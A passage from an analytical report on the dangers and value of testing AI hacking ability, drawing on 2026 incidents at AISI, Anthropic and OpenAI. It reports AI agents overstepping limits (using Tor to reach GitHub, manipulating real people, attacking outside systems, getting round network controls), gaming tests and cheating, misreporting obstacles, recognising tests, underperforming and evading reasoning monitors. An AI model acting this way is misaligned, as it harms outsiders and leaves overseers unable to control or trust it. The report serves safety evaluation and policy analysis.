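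The maintainer refused the code. A suspicious member of the public ran it, but in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly enter. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented real harm.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's record within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

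The response was quick once the alarm went off, but the behaviour had begun earlier, on 25 July. The agent set off the alarm by using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosts the software project. An agent that sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might have carried on for longer. Still, AISI found its problem in three days, while Anthropic needed months. The people who thought their tests were offline had less reason to look for outgoing traffic.

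Faults in the test contributed to the agents going out of bounds. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within bounds. AISI also had not explicitly told the agents not to use the open internet in this way or manipulate people, because it assumed that models with safety training would not need to be told. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is still unsure when, or to what extent, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It plans an independent review by METR and was still deciding the scope when it disclosed the incident.

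### Two rates that measure different things

Anthropic's first search found 6 affected runs in 141,006, or about 0.004%. AISI found 10 in 122, or about 8%. The second rate is more than 1,900 times the first, but this ratio doesn't measure how much opening the connection on purpose increased the danger.

Anthropic counted only cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real system, whereas AISI counted any action outside the bounds of the test, including failed attempts. AISI's total would have been much lower under Anthropic's standard, because its agents' most serious attempts failed.

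The tests also differed in exposure to the internet. AISI's agents had access from the start, while the models in Anthropic's tests had been told they had none and could only discover the connection by chance. The 141,006 runs are all those in which a model could have got online, whether or not it did. The number of runs in which a model did get online would be a better basis for comparison, but Anthropic has not given it. If it were 600, for instance, the rate would be 1% instead of 0.004%.

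The tasks and models also differed. AISI used two demanding ranges, while Anthropic's figure covers a large collection of hacking tests. The Anthropic runs that went wrong involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In a collection with many short exercises, most agents have little time to run out of legitimate options. More than a third of AISI's runs used Mythos 5, the model that did worst in Anthropic's experiments.

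Finally, AISI and Anthropic looked for incidents differently. AISI's staff combined automated scanning with expert reading of a small set of runs. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search a much larger set, and the search missed a batch of records altogether. The fourth incident came from that batch, so it would be wrong simply to change the rate to 7 in 141,006. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic found the hacks because it went looking for them, and that nobody knows how widespread such hacking is.

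The events behind each rate were not independent. The same mistake about the same company occurred in four of Anthropic's six runs. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and messages on GitHub that later agents found and used.

Each organisation can still use its own rate to plan. In the break-even rule, *a* is the chance of an accident in the whole test, which may involve thousands of runs, so a developer that considers only the risk of a single run will badly underestimate it. If 1 in 23,500 runs goes wrong, a programme of 10,000 similar runs has about a 35% chance of at least one incident (1 − e^(−10,000/23,500)), assuming for simplicity that the runs are independent. At AISI's rate, just 20 runs would have about an 82% chance.

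### Careless testing, dangerous models or both

Many outside commentators blame the testers. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that many people in cybersecurity would regard Anthropic's safeguards as "sloppy", and that an ordinary security company could face lawsuits for similar mistakes. In ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*, Jake Moore of the security firm ESET called the Anthropic cases a clear design fault, since the models could reach the outside world only because people had given them the means. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents, which had an open connection and no filters, attacked real targets.

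The charge of carelessness is justified. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and both Anthropic and Irregular could have checked the connection before starting. AISI's choice was more defensible, because realism was a benefit and staff knew the connection was open. But AISI put agents online without live monitoring and relied on a risk assessment made for weaker models.

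Anthropic adds that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but they would have blocked the tests as well. The filters react within the first few thousand tokens, probably because the instructions describe a hacking exercise. Anthropic also has systems that review records after a run, but one of them would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

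Careless testing explains how agents reached real organisations, but not why some models behaved so much worse than others. AISI's runs allow a rough comparison. Since one of the 10 affected runs used Sol, the other nine used Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

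All seven models had internet access and ran without their developers' filters, but one model caused nearly all the trouble. The same model behaved similarly in Irregular's environment and did worst in Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulations. The false claim that there was no internet access cannot fully explain this behavior, because AISI openly gave its agents access.

The case of the matching company name suggests a fault mostly in the test. Irregular says that models from several customers, all developers, made the same error, and an explicit ban was enough to stop Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays. The Mythos 5 incidents are stronger evidence of a fault in the model, because it continued in many replays despite good evidence that it was on the real internet.

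AISI's comparison is not conclusive. Some of the other models may have lacked the skill to cause trouble, and the nine Mythos 5 runs were partly connected through the accounts and messages left on GitHub. The mistaken instructions may also have affected some models more often than others. A fairer comparison would give every model the same correctly written task, with a simulated internet and no way to find earlier agents' work. Even then, a model could correctly decide that nothing around it is real, a difficulty Anthropic met in its own simulations.

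## What is lost when the tests are made safer

Testers can make a hacking test safer by closing the network, leaving the model's protections on, giving stricter instructions or allowing less computing power. Any of these changes might also hide what the test was supposed to find. Few studies have changed only one setting at a time, but the available comparisons suggest that some precautions hide far more than others.

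### Product safeguards and stricter instructions

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often its models attack systems outside their task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic instructions it normally gives research models with the instructions and surrounding software of a public product. OpenAI reports that the product's set-up could reduce out-of-scope attacks by more than a hundredfold.

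The report is vague about this result. It identifies the product as ChatGPT in one passage and as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. The Codex passage also describes the experiments as preliminary. The report doesn't give the number of runs or the rates, so the fall could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. "Can drop" may also refer to the best case rather than the average.

The comparison suggests that the models attack outside systems less often when their instructions encourage them to stay within bounds, but it does not measure their hacking capability. The models' ExploitGym scores under the two set-ups would show whether the safer one also hid some of their skill, but OpenAI has not published them.

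Telling a model to stay within the test's scope probably hides little of its hacking ability, because breaking into Hugging Face was never part of the skill that ExploitGym measures. The instruction might even make the score more accurate, since fewer agents would reach the answer by a forbidden route. Filters, however, block the hacking task itself, so a test with OpenAI's product filters on would mostly have measured the filters.

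A hundredfold reduction would also not replace containment. If a developer runs 20,000 agents and 2% of them would attack an outside system, the reduction leaves 4 attackers instead of 400, and one may be enough to cause an incident. The benefit could be larger, since agents in July drew others into the attack through a message board, but OpenAI's comparison does not show whether it is.

Monitoring is another precaution that need not hide any skill, because the agent can show its abilities until somebody stops it. OpenAI's "auto-review" system uses a second model to check risky actions before they happen. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on records from the July attack, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both claims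 concern an attack that OpenAI had already studied closely, so they are weaker evidence of how the systems would handle an unfamiliar one.

### The case for publishing two results

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should test a model both with and without safeguards and publish both results. The test without safeguards shows what an attacker could get from the model after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model, and the test with them shows whether they work.

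They illustrated this with four models that were already fairly old. They measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions that were related to weapons but harmless enough not to trigger its safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and recorded how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
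|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

Comparing the risks of these models requires both compliance rates and knowledge scores. o1 had a similar compliance rate to Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it scored considerably higher on knowledge and would be more dangerous if stolen. GPT-4o had a similar knowledge score to o1, but it complied with half of the dangerous requests.

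Bowen and colleagues call this a proof of concept rather than a safety evaluation, and their thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance were arbitrary. They needed the harmless questions because they had no access to versions of the models without safeguards. Such questions can reveal some of a model's knowledge while its safeguards stay on. A hacking agent is harder to test this way because it has to carry out something that looks like an attack, which a good filter will react to.

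A review of companies' reports found that OpenAI had published results for o1 both with safeguards and in a low-refusal version, Anthropic had reported only on low-refusal versions of its models, and Google had reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards. To publish both kinds of result while limiting the risk, a developer can test the protected product in its normal setting and the unprotected model in a much more isolated one.

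### Small budgets hide the hardest tasks

Limiting an agent's computing budget makes a test cheaper and gives the agent less time to go wrong, but it also lowers the score. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported that in early July 2026 AISI warned policymakers that cheap tests may lead them to underestimate what models can do.

The cyber evidence comes from 71 capture-the-flag tasks and ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model made five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It received feedback on whether it had succeeded, but not on partial progress. The researchers recorded how many tokens a model had used when it first solved a task. One long attempt therefore also shows whether the model would have solved the task under a smaller token limit, assuming it would have worked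 the same way.

McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving as they approached 50 million tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks needed nearly the full budget.

The extra 8% were mostly long tasks, which matter most for judging danger. AISI measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions,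 so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

A small token budget also understates progress, because newer models make better use of extra computing. For models released over the previous year, AISI's estimated trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A tester who keeps the same small budget to make results comparable will therefore miss more of a model's ability with each generation.

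The effect depends on the task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, raising the budget from its usual level to 10 million tokens added only about 0.3 points. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, as a hacker can by trying an attack. The hacking results are less tightly controlled than the rest of the study, because McFadyen and colleagues took them from earlier tests of a different set of models.

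Testers can look for the point at which a larger budget stops improving a model's results, but results can level off for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it apparently could not get any further, while the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the range. A larger budget would probably not have helped Sonnet 4.5, and a harder range would have shown more about Mythos Preview. AISI also found, in work with Irregular, that the cost per success falls at first as budgets grow, then rises, with agents continuing attempts they have already ruined.

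Safety and information conflict most directly when testers decide how long an agent can work. More time lets an agent finish a difficult attack, but it also gives the agent more opportunities to leave the exercise. OpenAI's agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked, and the affected Anthropic runs lasted many hours.

### What a closed network can still reveal

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. The network had stronger defences than AISI's earlier ranges and no planted route for an attacker. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it.

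Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Every run took place without internet access and with the models' safeguards disabled. Isolation did not prevent the two Astra models from showing advanced hacking skill.

AISI had left internet access on in July partly so that agents could download tools. In Zero Energy, the agents built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Downloading more software may matter less for models this capable than it did for their predecessors.

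AISI did not run the same range with internet access, so nobody knows how much a connection would have added. This matters most for Sol, which might have done better with outside tools and research. AISI believes that even the Astra models' abilities "likely exceed" what it reported, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The result also has limits unrelated to the internet. The range had automated protection but no human defenders, and a set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. A mistake in a closed range mainly makes the result less reliable, whereas in July a mistake in AISI's instructions had contributed to agents acting against outsiders.

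A cap of 50 million tokens would have turned at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes into failures, because its median run used 73.1 million.

A closed test can also reveal how a model behaves. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI experiment in which everything outside the model was simulated. The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios about difficult hacking exercises. Most began partway through, with a summary of failed attempts, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models, mainly Claude Opus 5, invented the response to each command, so no command could reach a real system.

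The experiment measured how often a model, without being asked, tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project unrelated to its assigned target. This is called a supply-chain attack because the damage reaches everyone who uses the project. With OpenAI's hacking filters off, GPT-6 Astra attempted one in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never attempted one, but it was tested on a smaller set of scenarios.

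Some runs ended while a model was still trying to set up a false identity, so the rates might have been higher with more time. But the researchers had asked for scenarios likely to produce bad behaviour, so the figures are not estimates of how often Astra would do this in ordinary hacking tests.

Souly and colleagues then took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of bounds in early testing and changed one sentence, adding that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Completed attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. This comparison is much clearer than OpenAI's because the counts are public and the researchers changed only the instruction. It supports the idea that clear limits help a great deal, but Astra still ignored them in about 8% of the runs that included them.

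The simulation also exposed a weakness in a common piece of test software. Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs on the ten scenarios. Each time, it received an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after recognising that the message was automatic. An automatic reply that refused permission would be an easy precaution and would still let a model use all its skill on the assigned target.

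OpenAI, by contrast, reports that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in its tests. In one of them, the propensity test described earlier, Sol often went after forbidden targets and Astra never did. Both sets of results may be accurate, because the scenarios differ and AISI based its own on recent incidents. But a developer that relied on only one set would reach the wrong conclusion about how the models compare in the other set's scenarios.

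AISI knew what to simulate partly because agents had already attempted such attacks on real people. AISI's later *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) combines 100 simulated scenarios with a study of the worst record from its July incident. AISI acknowledges that finding new kinds of failure remains an open problem. Simulation is therefore a good substitute for repeating a dangerous test, but it is less certain to reveal a danger that nobody has thought of.

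### Scores that depend on how testers treat cheating

Even ideal settings would not produce a reliable score if the model cheats. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

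METR calculated the result in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is almost seven working weeks.

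Each of the three ways to score an attempt in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting it as a failure can underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it has not shown. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the resulting numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, but based this judgment on the general trend in AI and on other scores that OpenAI supplied.

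Hacking tests have the same problem. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some hacking skill, but perhaps not the skill the testers wanted to measure.

Cutting off a model's internet access can make its test score more informative as well as reducing the danger to outsiders. OpenAI found that most cheating in its training runs involved finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of files, and cutting off access removes the first of these sources. It does not stop a model from attacking the test itself, and may encourage this if the task is impossible. Testers still have to read the records and check that the model solved each task in the intended way.

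### Models that recognise a test

In an experiment it described in April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform to see what the agent could learn about its surroundings. AISI had taken steps to hide this information, but the agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the organisation's research history. The experiment shows that a closed environment can contain enough clues for an agent to work out where it is, though a single experiment can't show how often this happens.

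A model that recognises a test might behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it believes that nobody can get hurt. In AISI's simulation, Astra sometimes cited being in a simulation as a reason to attack. Souly and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their results. Astra discussed whether it was in a simulation more often than the two older models did, which may explain part of its higher rate.

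They doubt that Astra's belief that its targets were fake explains all of its attacks. Astra often attacked while unsure whether its targets were real, and sometimes after describing them as probably real. It also cited nonexistent faults in the simulation. In one case, it called a code fake for being one character too short, although the code had the correct 64 characters. Such reasoning may be an excuse for an attack rather than its cause.

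METR also observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured because Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see. If a later model behaved much better, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

This problem affects tests of conduct more than tests of skill, because a model that completes a cyber range has the skill to do so whether or not it recognises the test. More realistic simulations can help, and AISI tried to make its simulation more realistic after Astra noticed faults in earlier versions. But a fully convincing simulation of the internet would be difficult to build, and connecting the model to the real internet puts outsiders at risk.

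### The price of each precaution

Testers lose relatively little by isolating a model that can build the tools it needs, and they can install likely tools in advance. They still lose evidence about attacks that depend on researching or deceiving people outside the network, though a simulation can supply some of it. If a weaker model fails, they cannot tell whether it lacked skill or only a tool it could have found online.

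Testers lose almost all the information about hacking ability when they leave the filters on, because the test may end before the agent has done anything difficult. Such a test is useful for checking the product but cannot replace one without filters. Testers should lose much less information by setting clear limits, refusing to grant extra permission and monitoring the test live, and they can do all of these with the filters off.

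A smaller budget removes evidence about the longest attacks, and testers have no proven substitute for that evidence. AISI is trying to predict performance at large budgets from runs with small ones. Until that works, testers who cut the budget for safety should treat the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, especially if it was still improving when they stopped it.

How much information a tester should give up for safety depends on how dangerous the test is. In the first example of the break-even rule, the chance of an accident was 5%, the loss from one was 100 and the test was worth 100 × r, where r is the chance that it finds the ability and changes a decision. A precaution that lowered the chance of an accident to 1% would reduce the expected loss by 4, so it would be worthwhile only if it lowered r by less than 0.04. For the more capable model in that section, the chance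 of an accident was 20%, the loss was 400 and the test was worth 200 × r. Lowering the chance of an accident to 5% would reduce the expected loss by 60, which would justify letting r fall from 0.5 to as little as 0.2. On these figures, a tester should accept a much less informative test of a very capable model if that makes an accident much less likely.

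## Decisions that test results changed

Under the break-even rule, a hacking test is worth its danger only if somebody acts on the result. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. In August and September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for hacking and limited what most users could do with it. Later in September, OpenAI shelved that model's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Of these three decisions, only the first two resulted from hacking tests, and the simulated network attacks that attract the most attention were probably not the main reason for either.

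### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic suspected during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to the model's system card, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing how the model behaved before staff could use it widely, something the company had never done before. Internal use began on 24 February.

The usual hacking exercises were too easy. Anthropic ran 35 tasks from Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag exercises, and Mythos Preview solved every task in all ten trials. Anthropic learned more from tests on real software. In one, the model received 50 categories of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of its defences removed, and had to turn them into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred earlier attempts. Mythos Preview did it reliably and could use four separate flaws, compared with one for Opus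 4.6. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, as could more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic says it based this decision on the hacking results. Its researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks worried them most.

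AISI published its result, 3 completed attempts out of 10 on The Last Ones, only after the announcement. It also reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Anthropic already had similar findings, including a completed cyber range, from outside testers it does not name, and it considered these findings in its overall risk assessment. But its explanation of the restriction cites the flaws found in real software, not the range. The range result therefore probably confirmed a decision that Anthropic had other reasons to make.

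The outside testers also found that the model was very good at escaping from a sandbox through known flaws or configuration mistakes, but it discovered no new way out of one that was up to date and properly configured. This showed how important it would be to maintain the sandbox when testing a similar model.

This case supports measuring hacking ability more than it supports removing a model's protections to do so. Anthropic says the evaluations in its system card used the final model with safeguards unless otherwise noted, and it notes no exception for its own hacking tests, which still made the model's skill obvious.

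Without any hacking tests, Anthropic would probably have released Mythos Preview to the public in the spring. It had made every earlier model with a published system card generally available. Staff might still have noticed the model's hacking skill during ordinary work, though perhaps later and with less idea of its extent.

The restriction only briefly delayed public access to this level of ability, though that access came with safeguards. In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions: Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk hacking work, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, with those safeguards lifted. The tests therefore gave defenders about two months with such a model before the public had one, and gave Anthropic time to build the safeguards. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction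 "sounds necessary". The tests also let software maintainers repair the flaws that the model found, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. The break-even rule leaves out this direct benefit.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It then spent more than three weeks collecting evidence for its rating.

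Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model develops attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, all in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led trials, it produced complete working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

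The published scores on the new set reflect the access OpenAI gives defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme, which is less restricted than the ordinary product. Unlike the Mythos case, this one therefore gives some support to testing more than the public version's safeguards allow.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. The release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised paying ChatGPT users access within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced hacking work, with Daybreak Blue to follow. For other users, OpenAI added monitoring that could interrupt a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the monitoring might also stop legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security.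 In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

The link between test and decision is clearer for Astra than for Mythos Preview, because OpenAI's policy ties the Critical level to specific duties. Without the tests, OpenAI would probably have treated Astra as High, like Sol, and might not have limited Astra's most advanced hacking work to a few testers.

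OpenAI would have added some of the new protection without the test score, since it had strengthened its safeguards against hacking at every launch since February. The two-week pause in some of its training and much of the new monitoring and isolation followed the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to separate the effect of the score from that of the attack. The length of the delay is also uncertain. The release came 27 days after the August announcement, but OpenAI's announcements do not give the date it had originally planned.

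### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October but dropped the plan because of alignment test results. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the article does not name. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued without asking the user's permission, relied on outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to describe its actions accurately.

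*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on a trade-off. The new model was less prone to what Jain called "model laziness", the tendency to make less effort when a task becomes difficult. But a persistent agent may also be more likely to overstep its instructions. OpenAI had also trained the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be persistent.

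Without these tests, the model would probably have reached users in October, since OpenAI had already planned the launch. In one respect this is the most impressive of the three decisions, because OpenAI gave up a release altogether. But the model's hacking ability was not the reason. GPT-6 Astra had already reached the Critical level, and OpenAI had released it a few weeks earlier. Developers can run many tests of how a model behaves without attack tools or a connection to any real system, as AISI did when it simulated Astra's attacks on outsiders. The case therefore supports testing in general more than it supports hacking tests.

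The two kinds of test overlap. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists an alignment test built on difficult ExploitGym tasks. That test may have been one of the two on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse.

Recent events may also have given the test results more weight in the decision. On 20 September, another OpenAI model, which was supposed to be offline during training, got round a network control and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Sam Altman had also backed calls that month for slower AI development.

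### Unwelcome results that did not stop a release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved version 6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

The hacking results did affect this release. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in a test on recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra took control in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems but did not solve the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on hacking help, acknowledging that this would hinder some legitimate research and make the new models less useful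 than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. A developer has little commercial reason to make a stronger model less helpful, so the restrictions are fairly good evidence that the tests influenced the decision.

Other results did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's findings that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI responded to a fall in resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, by making both 6.2 models refuse more high-risk requests. Infobae adds that OpenAI was still investigating why the models left out obstacles.

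OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because the model reported its own work inaccurately. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the same problem in a section headed "Blocker Deception". The problem may have been milder in GPT-6.2, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, or OpenAI may have accepted in November a level of inaccuracy it had rejected in September. Press accounts of the September decision give no scores, so readers cannot compare the two models.

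OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra even though its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI took the trend seriously but released the model, arguing that most of this evidence came from tests in which it was instructed to evade monitoring and that its conduct was better overall. That argument is reasonable, but it means relying on the model's good behaviour when checks on that behaviour have become less reliable.

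A developer can also act before its tests are conclusive, as OpenAI did on 7 August. It had also set out extra protections in June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology. Acting early makes sense when the evidence is worrying and further tests take time. But it reduces the value of those tests, because the developer has already adopted many of the protections it would need after a bad result. By the time OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating, it had been tightening its controls for more than three weeks. In the break-even rule, the *r* for a second round of tests covers only the decisions that the first round left open. A second round is harder to justify if the developer will do the same thing whatever the result, but it can still be worthwhile if it might clear the model or show that the protections are too weak.

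### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under earlier versions, the company had to determine which "AI Safety Level" applied to each model and therefore which protections the model needed. Tests could show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy still requires Anthropic to report whether a model has crossed the thresholds, but it gives more weight to an overall judgement of risk, which the company publishes in regular reports.

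The new version also dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers, several of whom are prominent critics of how companies develop AI, called this "moving the goalposts" but still gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+.

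The change weakens the case for testing, because a company is more likely to act on a bad result if it has pledged to. Breaking a pledge in public also harms the company. Without a pledge, managers who receive an alarming score have to decide whether to act on it while their competitors carry on.

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview in April complicates this criticism. It came less than two months after Anthropic weakened its policy, and Anthropic says explicitly that the policy did not require it. Contributors to the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* disagree about what this means. On one reading, the policy had failed, since it would have let through a model that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous for general release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might have seen a specific danger from hacking, distinct from the dangers of scale and general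 intelligence that the policy addresses.

Either way, the restriction was voluntary. That reflects well on Anthropic's judgement in April, but it gives outsiders little basis for predicting what the company would do if a competitor were about to release a similar model.

### Why the record is hard to read

Almost everything known about the reasons for these decisions comes from the companies that made them. AISI could measure Mythos Preview's skill independently, but it could not establish why Anthropic restricted the model. Even the release date is debatable. Anthropic said in its April announcement that partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos* argues that, under its own rules, the company should therefore have published its risk assessment earlier.

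Companies also have a reason to exaggerate, because calling a model too dangerous to release advertises its power. Some sceptics accused Anthropic of overstating what Mythos Preview could do. This suspicion fits OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because the company had to admit that its new model was more deceptive than the old one.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the tests, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offers a rough comparison with Mythos Preview. AISI found that GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. If the sceptics are right, Anthropic's restriction may have prevented little harm.

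The comparison is limited because OpenAI's products come with safeguards against hacking, so the uneventful launch is weak evidence of what people could have done with an unprotected model. Two models with the same score on a range can also differ in their ability to find new flaws in real software, which was Anthropic's main concern. Still, the two companies responded differently to models with the same score, which is evidence against the range as a guide to decisions.

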